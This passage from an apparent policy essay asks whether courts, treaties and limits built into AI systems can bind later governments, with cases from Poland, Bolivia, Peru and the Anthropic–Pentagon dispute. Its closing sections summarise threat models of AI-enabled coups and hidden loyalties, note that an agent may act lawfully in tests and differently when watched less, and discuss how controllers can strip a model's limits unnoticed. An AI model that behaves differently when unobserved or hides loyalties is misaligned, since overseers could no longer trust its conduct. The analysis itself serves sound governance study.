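The protection had gaps. Tusk's government considered the Tribunal unlawfully composed and stopped publishing its rulings in March 2024, much as Law and Justice had done in 2016. The Pegasus inquiry continued. The Tribunal also does not try criminal cases, and two former officials who faced charges received asylum from Orbán's government: Marcin Romanowski, a former deputy justice minister, in December 2024, and Zbigniew Ziobro, the former justice minister, in January 2026. Orbán lost office that spring and could no longer protect them.

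The presidency protected Law and Justice's policies more than the Tribunal did. The coalition lacked the three-fifths of votes in the Sejm needed to override a veto. When parliament passed bills to reform the Tribunal in 2024, President Duda sent them to the Tribunal for review instead of signing them. The veto stayed with an ally of the party in 2025, when Karol Nawrocki became president with its support. Without the presidential veto, the coalition could have changed the Tribunal by ordinary statute, as its predecessors had.

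Seats on the Tribunal first fell vacant under the coalition in December 2024. For about fifteen months the coalition left vacancies unfilled, reasoning that new judges would lend respectability to a body it considered unlawful. In March 2026 it changed course and elected six judges. President Nawrocki, an ally of Law and Justice, swore in only two of them, and the other four took their oaths in the Sejm without him. A president allied with the party had also decided which of the Sejm's judges to recognise in 2015.

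Versteeg suggests judging a court's independence by whether it can constrain politicians when it matters most without suffering retaliation. By that standard, any government that refuses to publish a court's rulings is attacking the court. Tusk's supporters reply that the Tribunal had no independence left to attack. They have a strong case, but Law and Justice can cite the Tusk government's refusal if it returns to office and wants to ignore a Tribunal that its rivals have filled.

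### Judges who change sides in Bolivia

Unlike Poland's captured judges, Bolivia's did not stay loyal to the party that had chosen them. Bolivia's 2009 constitution contained insurance for the opposition because President Evo Morales's party, the Movement for Socialism (MAS), lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to adopt a constitution alone. MAS had wanted unlimited re-election, according to *How the Bolivian Constitutional Court Helped the Morales Regime* (Verdugo 2017). The final text allowed Morales only one more term and expressly counted the term he was already serving toward the limit.

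The constitutional tribunal was supposed to enforce this bargain. Voters choose its judges, but only from a list that the legislature has approved by a two-thirds vote. MAS won two-thirds of the seats in the first election under the new constitution, so it could draw up the list alone. In 2013 the tribunal accepted a law that didn't count Morales's first term toward the term limit. Voters narrowly rejected a further extension of the limit in a 2016 referendum. In November 2017 the tribunal unanimously set the limit aside, holding that it violated politicians' right to run for office. The judges relied on early drafts of the constitution, written before the opposition had won its concessions.

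Verdugo (2019), in *The fall of the Constitution's political insurance*, argues that agreeing on insurance is only the first step, since a government can delay putting it into effect or find ways to remove it. In Bolivia the court itself removed the insurance. It failed differently in Hungary, where the judges resisted until a new majority outnumbered them.

Morales resigned in 2019 after a disputed election, and his party returned to power under Luis Arce, who later became his rival. In December 2023 the tribunal ruled that nobody has a right to indefinite re-election, which kept Morales out of the 2025 election. The judges also extended their terms, which were due to end that month. They needed the Arce government to tolerate the extension and had nothing to gain from Morales.

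The judges' prospects may explain why the two courts behaved differently. Polish judges serve a single nine-year term, and Tusk's coalition did not accept the Tribunal as lawful whatever it decided, so the judges could gain little by changing sides. The Bolivian judges could keep their jobs by pleasing a new patron. If this is right, a captured court protects the party that captured it only when its judges have secure terms or no chance of reaching an agreement with the winners. Otherwise, the judges may be just as obedient to the next government. Two countries are too few to establish this, but it is consistent with the behavior of the Argentine justices who turned against governments they expected to fall.

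### How typical the failures are

Mexico, Hungary and Poland attract attention because their governments fought their courts openly. The Harvard Center for European Studies' *How Courts Undermine Democracy* (2026) lists all three, along with Brazil, India, Israel, Turkey and the United States, as countries where elected leaders clashed with judges while democracy was eroding. According to the paper, conventional wisdom holds that independent courts are "bulwarks" against such erosion. Someone might conclude from Hungary alone that courts always provide this protection or that they never do, depending on whether they knew only its court of the early 1990s or only the years after 2010.

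A fuller count covers 62 episodes of democratic decline that began in democracies between 1945 and 2024. It records how often high courts actively helped the decline, how often they lost their independence after the regime changed, and how often they kept it despite the threat. The courts' role differed between countries that started with strong liberal institutions and practices and countries that did not.

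The categories fit some cases better than others. Bolivia's tribunal actively helped Morales. Mexico's Supreme Court stayed independent until the amendment replaced its members. Hungary's court lost its independence and then helped the government, so its category depends on the period considered. Hungary in 2010 and Poland in 2015 had stronger liberal institutions than Bolivia had when Morales began to evade his term limit. In a country like Bolivia, the court may have so little independence to fight over that a party cannot count on a long public battle to warn it.

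Even 62 episodes cannot show how often courts protect the parties that created them, because they include only countries where democracy was already in trouble. They leave out defeated parties that went to court, won their cases and waited for the next election, as well as some attacks on courts in places where democracy survived. In 2016, as Versteeg recounts, Republican legislatures in Arizona and Georgia each added two seats to their state's highest court, and opponents accused them of packing it.

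In France, the insurance worked without much conflict. After Giscard d'Estaing lost the presidency in 1981, the new Socialist government set out to nationalise banks and large industrial firms. Opposition deputies used the right of referral that he had given them in 1974, and in January 1982 the Constitutional Council held that the compensation for shareholders was too low. The government raised it and went ahead. Four years later the Socialists lost their majority and referred the new right-wing government's privatisation law to the same Council. The judges upheld it on condition that the state did not sell the firms for less than they were worth.

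## Do human-rights treaties bind later governments?

France's parties could each rely on the Constitutional Council because neither tried to take it over while in office. Democrats who expect less restraint from their successors may prefer judges abroad. Moravcsik argues that this is why new democracies wanted a binding European court in 1950, but his main evidence came from a single set of European negotiations. If he is right, new democracies elsewhere should also have joined such bodies more readily than other states, and membership should have made some difference when a hostile government came to power.

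### New democracies and the UN treaties

In *Why Commit?*, Simmons looked for the same pattern worldwide. The main test concerns the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects nearly the same rights as the European Convention but is overseen only by a committee whose findings are not legally binding. Simmons scored each country from 0 to 6 for every year since the treaty took effect in 1976. A country got 1 point for signing, 2 for ratifying and more for accepting optional duties, such as letting individuals complain to the committee.

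Unstable democracies committed themselves less than other democracies did, the opposite of what we would expect if lock-in explained who joined. With non-democracies as the baseline, the estimated effect was 1.39 for countries democratic since about the First World War, 0.59 for those democratic since the Second World War or independence, and 0.38 for democracies that had fallen below the threshold at some time since 1945. Simmons also tested how much a country's democracy score had fluctuated and how much it had recently improved, but neither had a significant effect.

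A country's commitments depended much more clearly on those of its neighbours. Simmons attributes this to socialization, in which governments accept obligations their peers treat as normal. Among five other UN treaties, there was evidence of lock-in only for the convention against torture, where unstable democracies were barely ahead of the oldest ones (0.66 against 0.55).

The influence of neighbours is weaker evidence against lock-in than it seems. Dictatorships fell in regional waves, in Latin America in the 1980s and in Eastern Europe after 1989, so neighbouring countries may have joined the treaties at around the same time because they all feared a relapse. The weakness of the UN committees is a bigger problem for the test. The committees can only comment on a coup, so they offer very little to a democrat who fears one. New democracies may have wanted to bind their successors but seen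 that these treaties would not do it.

### Costlier commitments

*Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization* (Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse, 2013) scores each of 57 international organisations and 36 UN treaties from 0 to 10 by how much it limits members' sovereignty. Each gets a point for every feature such as regular reports on members, a means of enforcement or a requirement that members be democratic. The League of Arab States scores 2, the UN convention on discrimination against women 6, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, 8.

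The data cover 173 countries between 1945 and 2000. Democratising states were no more likely than others to join a human-rights body in a given year, but they accepted higher sovereignty costs when they did. Hafner-Burton and colleagues say these costs were roughly double those accepted by other states. Their published coefficients imply a smaller gap, with costs at most about 50 per cent higher than for stable autocracies and 35 per cent higher than for stable democracies. Both differences are statistically significant.

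A state that joined several bodies in one year received the sum of their scores, so the measure partly reflects how many bodies it joined. The result still holds when the average or the highest score replaces the sum. It also holds when members of the European Union are excluded, but that test still includes countries that were seeking to join the EU. The EU all but requires applicants to join human-rights bodies, so some democratising states may have joined them to gain EU membership. Hafner-Burton and colleagues accept that such inducements, lock-in and a wish to signal good intentions would each produce the same pattern.

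### Regional courts

Hill, in *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, objects that this list mixes courts with bodies that hardly supervise their members, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Hill studied a simpler decision, whether a state accepted the jurisdiction of a regional human-rights court that could publicly rule against it. The data cover 41 European states from 1950 to 1998, the year the European Court's jurisdiction became compulsory, and 29 states in the Americas from 1969 to 2004.

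In the Americas, the results fit lock-in well. States were more likely to accept the Inter-American Court after becoming more democratic, and countries with middling levels of democracy were more likely to accept it than dictatorships or the strongest democracies. Uruguay accepted the court about seven weeks after an elected president took over from the military in 1985. Chile took five months and Argentina about nine. Hill found no such pattern for the UN covenant, which El Salvador's junta ratified in 1979 as civil war was spreading.

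The European results are weaker. Middling democracies were again more likely to accept the court, but a recent transition had no clear effect. Spain, Portugal and Greece waited four or five years after their dictatorships ended, which is a long time for a government that fears a relapse. The old democracies of Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg had all accepted the court by 1958, while Italy, a newer democracy, waited until 1973. Many Eastern European countries accepted it just as the Council of Europe was making acceptance compulsory, so they may have been responding to pressure.

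Even the American results could have another explanation. Most of the steady democracies that stayed out of the court, including the United States, Canada and Jamaica, share a British legal tradition that may make governments wary of foreign judges. Simmons found the same reluctance towards the UN treaties. Hill controls for legal tradition, but the region has few old democracies without a British one. The clearest example is Costa Rica, which accepted the court and hosts it.

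Beall (2020), in *Trading Sovereignty for Self-Determination*, argues instead that governments in the global South gave regional bodies power so that former colonial powers would have less excuse to enforce human rights themselves. During Burundi's political crisis after 2015, for example, the government admitted African Union observers but refused to cooperate with UN investigators. This motive would lead both abusive and reforming governments to accept regional supervision. It may explain why states built regional bodies, but it does not explain why Latin American states accepted the court's jurisdiction so soon after their dictators left.

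### Reassuring others and binding successors

A new democracy that joins a court may be trying to convince investors, voters or foreign governments of its good intentions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any government gains 4 from being believed, but that joining the court would make a government that respects rights lose 1 and one that intends to torture its opponents lose 6. Only the first will join, so outsiders can infer that a member intends to respect rights. If the court is so weak that the second would lose only 3, both will join, and outsiders can't use membership to distinguish them.

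The next government plays no part in this calculation. A government that joins to send a signal gets its payoff of 4 now, even if its successor leaves the court. Lock-in works only if a successor would lose too much by abusing rights or withdrawing, even though it never made the promise and may not care about its predecessor's reputation. Both motives favour strong courts, so we cannot tell from the timing of acceptances which one led a government to join.

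The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, is a better test. Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, argue that autocratic governments emerging from civil war join it to bind themselves. Rebels have no reason to believe such a government's promise to stop committing atrocities, but the government makes that promise more believable by exposing its own leaders to prosecution.

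Between 1998 and 2007, autocracies with a recent civil war ratified the International Criminal Court's treaty at 2.8 times the rate of peaceful autocracies. Democracies with a recent civil war ratified at 0.37 times that rate, perhaps because their own courts could already hold officials to account. Peaceful democracies, which had little to fear from the court, ratified at more than twelve times the rate.

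Simmons and Danner also tested whether governments joined the ICC to restrain their successors. If they had, countries that had recently had a civil war should have been more likely to join when their regimes were unstable or newly democratic, but they were not. The ICC evidence therefore gives some support to the idea that governments join to bind themselves, but almost none to the idea that they join to bind their successors.

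*Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, a reply to Simmons and Danner, disputes the evidence that governments join the court to bind themselves. It agrees that peaceful democracies join most readily but finds that autocracies with weak courts and a violent past tend to stay out. Those that do join may also hope to use the court against their enemies. Uganda's government, for example, referred the crimes of a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, to the court. The prosecutor replied that he would investigate all sides, but the court has publicly charged only rebels.

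### How hard it is to leave

A government that wants to bind its successors has to worry about how easily they can withdraw. The main treaties differ.

| Treaty | Notice required | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| European Convention | Six months | No exit in the first five years |
| American Convention | One year | No exit in the first five years |
| ICC treaty | One year | Duties incurred as a member continue |
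| UN covenant on civil and political rights | No exit clause | States can leave its complaints procedure on three months' notice |

Under Article 58 of the European Convention, a state that leaves remains answerable for what it did before its exit took effect, and a state that no longer belongs to the Council of Europe also ceases to be a party to the Convention. The UN covenant is the hardest treaty in the table to leave, but it also has the least power to make a state do anything. When North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN replied that the covenant did not allow it.

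These terms are much weaker than constitutional entrenchment. A government can leave a treaty by sending a letter, unless its own law requires more. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the ICC without parliament's approval, and the government cancelled its notice. Argentina went further in 1994, when it gave the American Convention constitutional rank and required two-thirds of all members of each chamber to approve an exit. Politicians who wanted to bind their successors would have had more reason to do this than politicians who wanted only to make a good impression.

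A notice period can also outlast the government that gives notice. In late 2016 Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, announced that his country would leave the ICC, but he lost an election weeks later and his successor cancelled the withdrawal. Hungary gave notice under Viktor Orbán in June 2025, and the one-year notice period had not ended when he lost power in the spring of 2026. A six-month period gives voters less chance to replace the government before a withdrawal takes effect, and a notice period of any length does little against rulers who ignore it. In September 2025 the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger declared that they were leaving the ICC immediately.

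### What happened when hostile governments took over

In April 1967 a group of colonels seized power in Greece, which had ratified the European Convention on Human Rights. Greece had not accepted individual petition, so its citizens could not complain, but Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case. The commission that screened complaints found that the regime practised torture. In December 1969, as the other governments were about to vote on suspending Greece, the colonels withdrew Greece from the Council of Europe and gave notice that it would leave the Convention.

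The case embarrassed the colonels, but they stayed in power until July 1974, when their attempt to take control of Cyprus led to a Turkish invasion. The new civilian government rejoined the Council and the Convention that November. It had good reason to want protection against another coup, although the Convention had not prevented the last one or ended the colonels' rule.

Peru is a better test because a new democracy accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction there in January 1981, six months after an elected president replaced the military. In 1992 another elected president, Alberto Fujimori, used the army to close Congress, and his government later granted amnesty to soldiers who had murdered civilians. After the court ruled against his government in other cases, he announced in 1999 that Peru no longer accepted its jurisdiction. The court replied that Peru could end that jurisdiction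 only by leaving the whole American Convention, which takes a year.

Fujimori fell from power in November 2000, before he took that step. In March 2001 the court held that the amnesty had no legal effect, which helped prosecutors reopen the cases. Peruvian judges convicted Fujimori over two massacres in 2009. The democrats' decision in 1981 did not stop him from ruling as an autocrat for eight years, but it helped bring him to justice after he lost power.

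That result proved fragile under later Peruvian governments. In December 2023 Peru released Fujimori early despite the Inter-American Court's objections. In August 2025 President Dina Boluarte signed a new amnesty for soldiers and police accused of crimes in the 1980–2000 conflict, although the court had told Peru to suspend the bill.

Other governments have completed their withdrawals. Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention in 1999 because proceedings under it were delaying executions, and Venezuela left in 2013 under a government that regarded the Inter-American bodies as hostile. Burundi left the ICC in 2017, and the Philippines left in 2019 after the prosecutor began examining President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign of killings against drug suspects.

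Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the ICC, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. In March 2025 the government of his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., arrested him and sent him to The Hague. Marcos had been an ally of the Duterte family until they fell out. The treaty gave him a lawful way to hand over a rival, but he might never have used it without the quarrel.

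Russia joined the European Convention in 1998, while Boris Yeltsin was president. Under Vladimir Putin it often paid the compensation that the Strasbourg court ordered but left many of the underlying abuses in place, and a 2015 law let Russia's constitutional court declare Strasbourg rulings unenforceable. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention that September. Expulsion punished the government but also took a remedy away from its victims, because Russians cannot complain to Strasbourg about anything their state has done since September 2022.

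### Staying in and disobeying

Most governments that dislike a ruling stay in the treaty, pay the compensation and put off the rest. Stiansen (2019) examined 1,272 orders from the Inter-American Court against 21 states. The states had fully obeyed 71 per cent of orders to pay money, but only 24 per cent of orders to change a law and 15 per cent of orders that required prosecutions or other action by their courts. A government that wants to keep power will usually find it easier to pay a victim than to prosecute its own police.

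The European Court has a better record. States had carried out about two-thirds of the 3,735 judgments in Stiansen's analysis, which included some recent ones. In a separate study, Stiansen found that judgments requiring new legislation take longer to carry out but are no less likely to be carried out eventually. Delays can still last most of a politician's career. Britain took twelve years to respond to a 2005 ruling against its ban on prisoner voting, and then extended the vote to only a few prisoners. *Delays in the Implementation of ECtHR Judgments* (2019) reported that nearly 7,500 judgments were then awaiting completion, though many of these repeated the same complaint.

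Governments obey fastest when they already want the change. In June 2007 the European Court ruled by nine votes to eight that Norwegian schools favoured Protestant Christianity in religious education. The minister responsible came from a party that already wanted a more neutral curriculum, and parliament changed the law in 2008. Opposition politicians pointed to the eight dissenting judges and argued that the ruling did not require all the changes. If they had held a majority, they might have used the same arguments to change much less.

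Stiansen suggests that electoral uncertainty gives governments a further reason to obey international courts, extending Stephenson's argument about domestic ones. But the threat that keeps parties obedient is weaker here, because the Strasbourg court serves 46 countries and will go on hearing cases whatever one government does. A party that defies the court in office can still bring complaints to it in opposition, although its rivals may then ignore the rulings too.

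Close competition can also slow compliance. Stiansen found longer delays where more parties with different aims could block legislation, and in countries with proportional representation. A government that fears defeat may want to comply but lack the votes to pass the necessary law. Statistical tests should therefore separate rulings that need a new law from those that ministers can carry out alone. The effect of electoral uncertainty should be easier to see in the second group.

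Delays were also longer in countries without domestic judicial review, which weakens the case that foreign judges can replace domestic ones. Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, argues that these treaties work mainly because domestic judges, legislators and campaigners can enforce them against the government. Hathaway cites evidence that democracies which ratified the UN torture convention tortured less than they otherwise would have, while non-democracies which ratified it tortured more. A successor who takes control of the courts and silences campaigners therefore weakens the treaty too.

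Poland's government did this after 2015. In May 2021 the European Court ruled that a Constitutional Tribunal panel containing one of the irregularly chosen judges was not a lawful court. That November the Tribunal declared that the Convention's guarantee of a fair trial did not apply to it. The European ruling left the judges in place, but it gave the government's opponents authoritative support for their complaint, which they could use after taking power in 2023.

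A human-rights treaty therefore seldom restrains a successor who is determined to rule without opposition. It sometimes delays one, but mainly it makes abuse more politically damaging. That can deter a government that still needs foreign partners and the votes of people who respect the court. A ruler who has given up on both can accept the damage, as the Greek colonels did, though he may face further consequences after losing office.

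### Britain and the dispute over migration

Some elected governments now object to the European Convention's effect on migration policy. In May 2025 the leaders of nine states, including Denmark, Italy and Poland, complained that the Strasbourg court's rulings made it too hard to expel foreign criminals. That December, 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members called for a narrower reading of the ban on inhuman treatment and of the right to family life in such cases.

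In Britain, Reform UK promised to leave the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Conservatives adopted the same policy in October 2025. The Labour government said Britain would stay but planned legislation to make British judges give less weight to family life in deportation cases. Britain has no entrenched constitution, so a government with an ordinary majority in parliament could withdraw from the Convention within months.

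For Britain, the drawbacks of leaving the European Convention on Human Rights come largely from other agreements. The Northern Ireland peace agreement of 1998 commits Britain to giving the Convention effect there. Britain's post-Brexit agreement with the EU also allows the EU to end cooperation on policing and extradition if Britain leaves the Convention. These agreements probably discourage leaving more than the required six months' notice does. They may not discourage a party that wins votes by promising to leave, especially if leaving would mainly harm Northern Ireland or police forces.

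Governments that want fewer adverse rulings can get them if enough of them agree. No single government can quickly change the membership of the European Court of Human Rights, because each nominates candidates for only one seat and judges serve nine-year terms that cannot be renewed. But the judges depend on governments to carry out their rulings, so they have reason to pay attention when more than half of the member states object. A country that joined to guard against a hostile successor is therefore much less protected if most other members want the same change as that successor.

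## Could constraints built into AI systems bind future rivals?

Judges in Strasbourg, like national judges, depend on officials, police and soldiers to carry out their rulings. These people can also refuse a ruler's illegal orders, and a president who wants to cancel an election needs many of them to obey. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and civil servants, a head of state or the head of an AI company might seize power with very few human helpers.

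Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and small groups with sole access to the most capable models. They recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, letting outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. They also argue that powerful people share an interest in adopting these safeguards early. Nobody knows who will control the strongest systems, so even a leader who hopes to control them has reason to fear that someone else will.

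The argument that constraints built into AI systems could bind future rivals resembles the insurance theory of courts, in which drafters who cannot predict who will win the next election agree on neutral judges. But the comparison is an inference from the history of courts, and few limits on AI have yet been through a change of government.

### Proposals for AI systems that refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes more broadly that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. Agents here are systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that before governments entrust agents with public power, someone should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

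Current law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling them to follow the law with telling cows to follow it, and proposes giving agents legal duties without the full rights of persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds legal precedents for such a status but doubts that training can make obedience last, because an agent may act lawfully during tests and differently when watched less closely.

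Anthropic has tried to train a limit of this kind into its Claude models. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the character and conduct the company wants from the model. It notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even to requests from Anthropic. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the winner to account, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

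### Three kinds of rival

A government that limits later governments is in much the same position as the drafters of a constitution. Suppose Congress barred federal agencies from using AI agents that would obey illegal orders. The party in office would give up some freedom in exchange for more protection from AI-assisted surveillance or prosecution when it is in opposition. The first two conditions for insurance are a real chance of losing and a large loss if it happens. Both are easy to meet here, because American parties regularly lose office and the winner takes charge of the intelligence agencies.

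The government that adopts these constraints could also find them bearable. A government that does not intend to break the law loses little if its AI systems refuse to break it, just as Sánchez-Cuenca's devout government lost nothing by banning Sunday trading. It loses more if the systems often refuse lawful orders by mistake, or if foreign armies use systems without such limits.

The leaders of an AI developer may fear a different kind of successor, such as a new chief executive, impatient investors or a government that takes over the company. Control can change hands quickly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had gone.

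However, executives who lose control of a company have no regular election at which to win it back, so they have less use than a political party for judges, or AI systems, that treat the opposition fairly. They have more reason to want their own policies kept in force, which makes them look more like Hirschl's declining elites than Ginsburg's parties.

Competing developers might agree to limit one another, as political parties do in Stephenson's account of why governments obey courts. But those parties expect to be in opposition again, while a developer with a lasting lead in AI might not expect to fall behind. It would then have no reason to keep the agreement, however much it valued future benefits, just as a party sure of winning every election would have no reason to obey the courts.

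Mutual restraint could still work while leads are short and developers overtake one another often. An agreement would also have to be enforceable before any developer gained a decisive lead, because afterwards the others could do little about a breach.

### The value of a limit that a successor can remove

A limit provides little insurance if whoever governs next can easily remove it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a limit on government AI leaves a party 4 units worse off if it stays in office. If the party loses, rivals with unrestricted AI would do it 100 units of harm, and the limit would prevent half of that harm. If the limit were certain to survive the change of government, the party should want it whenever its chance of losing exceeded 4/54, or about 7 per cent.

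If the limit has only a one-in-ten chance of surviving, the expected saving after a defeat falls from 50 units to 5, and the chance of losing at which the party should want the limit rises to 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If the limit's chance of surviving is one in fifty, the party should want it only if its own chance of losing is at least 80 per cent. Fear of what rivals could do with AI therefore creates little demand for limits unless people believe the limits will last.

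Whoever controls an AI model can escape the limits its developers trained into it by retraining the model or switching to another. A ruler can replace judges too, but usually has to do so in public, by passing a law or forcing them out, which gives lawyers, opposition parties and the judges themselves time to object. A company or a ministry could replace a model without outsiders noticing.

Anthropic deliberately accepts this weakness in Claude's constitution because nobody can yet be sure that training has given a model the values its developer intended, and a model with bad values that resisted correction would be dangerous. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power but not to resist retraining or shutdown, even if Claude has strong evidence that the people in charge are acting illegitimately. Anthropic's later leaders could therefore remove the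 refusals that its present leaders put in. The company says it has internal safeguards against misusing its training process and wants to make them easier for outsiders to trust. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some models it trains for specialised uses.

### The executive order that lasted fifteen months

An executive order is a weak way for a government to limit AI. President Joe Biden signed one in October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents emergency powers over industry, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests. He also told federal agencies to manage the risks of the AI they used. Like most such orders, it gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. Donald Trump's party had campaigned on repealing it, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

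Biden's party could well have lost the 2024 election, and the next president could revoke the order with a signature. But the case is weak evidence of whether politicians want insurance against their rivals' use of AI, because Biden's officials were mainly concerned with accidents, security and discrimination, not with how a later president might treat the opposition.

In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance on how agencies use AI, but kept the requirements that they test high-impact systems and assess their effects before relying on them. A law that Trump signed in 2020 requires the office to issue guidance on the subject. That law may have helped preserve the requirements, or Trump's officials may have agreed with them.

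### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned limits set on a sitting government by a supplier rather than by an earlier government. But it shows how a powerful user may react to limits set by someone else. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts.

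American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for military use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all the limits on military use with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

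On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

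Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company could not enforce them technically, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The limits therefore depended on the Pentagon's willingness to honour them.

Refusals built into a product don't depend on the customer's goodwill in the same way. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The refusals didn't require anyone at Anthropic to monitor the agency, but the company could relax them for a customer it trusted. A government that controlled the supplier could presumably order it to relax other refusals.

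### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Lin noted that the day after the formal designation, an under secretary had written to Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract. She also noted that the government had since discussed working with the company on a new model, Mythos. Neither fact fits well with a real fear of sabotage.

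On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The law covers, among other things, people who might "manipulate" a system in order to disrupt it. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile actors, but the majority replied that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deceptive and subversive acts. She objected that the majority's reading would treat a contractor as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, criticises the ruling on similar grounds.

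On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November, so the panel's ruling stands for now.

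The appeals ruling raises the financial risk for a developer that wants to limit how governments use its models, because the developer could lose other business as well as the contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

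But even if Anthropic wins every appeal, its limits will not bind the Pentagon. Lin found the designation illegal but accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. The Pentagon planned to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, about as long as the notice period for a state leaving the European Convention. A government with several capable suppliers can replace a restrictive one without retraining a model.

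The Trump administration's refusal to accept Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is weak evidence against the insurance theory. Its opponents could win the presidency in 2028 and use the same tools against Republicans, but a later president could cancel the contract just as easily. Keeping the ban would therefore have restricted this administration without protecting its party afterwards. A better test would be whether Republicans also oppose a statute that binds every president and every supplier.

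### What law could add

A statute is harder to remove than an executive order or a contract. In the United States, a new president usually needs both chambers of Congress to repeal a statute, and the filibuster often lets a minority of senators prevent that. Law-following AI could make statutes more effective by stopping officials from ignoring a law they had not managed to repeal. Judges play a similar role in Landes and Posner's theory, where they keep applying an old law until the legislature openly changes it.

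A rule that AI systems refuse only illegal uses also addresses one of the Pentagon's objections. Hegseth asked for every lawful use, and this rule would not give a private company a veto over lawful operations. But it would protect opponents only as far as the law does. If Anthropic is right that surveillance law has fallen behind AI, a system could follow the law and still help a government watch millions of people.

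Courts pose a harder problem because the content of the law often depends on who interprets it. When Bolivia's tribunal set aside the presidential term limit in 2017, an AI system that accepted the tribunal's authority would have had to treat Evo Morales's candidacy as lawful. In Poland, a system would have had to choose between following the judges and following the officials who refused to publish their rulings. Law-following AI may therefore strengthen an independent court, but it could also help rulers who have already captured one.

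### What inspectors and rival developers could add

Outside inspectors could make it harder to secretly remove a limit from an AI model. They might examine how the developer trained the model, test whether it still refuses illegal orders, and confirm that an agency is using the version they approved. Like a ruling from a foreign court, their report would not stop a determined government, but it could warn legislators, judges and voters while they still had time to act.

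Inspectors could also reassure the government that inherits a system. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the appeals hearing in May. An incoming government may have the same worry about any system its rivals installed, because it cannot easily tell a neutral limit from a hidden loyalty. If it suspects a hidden loyalty, it has good reason to remove the whole system, including limits that would have protected everyone.

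As with judges, much depends on who appoints the inspectors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before military use, but they do so to learn whether it suits the Pentagon. An opposition party would need inspectors whom the government cannot choose alone. One solution might be to elect them by a two-thirds vote, as Germany does with constitutional judges, although Hungary and Mexico show that a landslide can defeat this safeguard.

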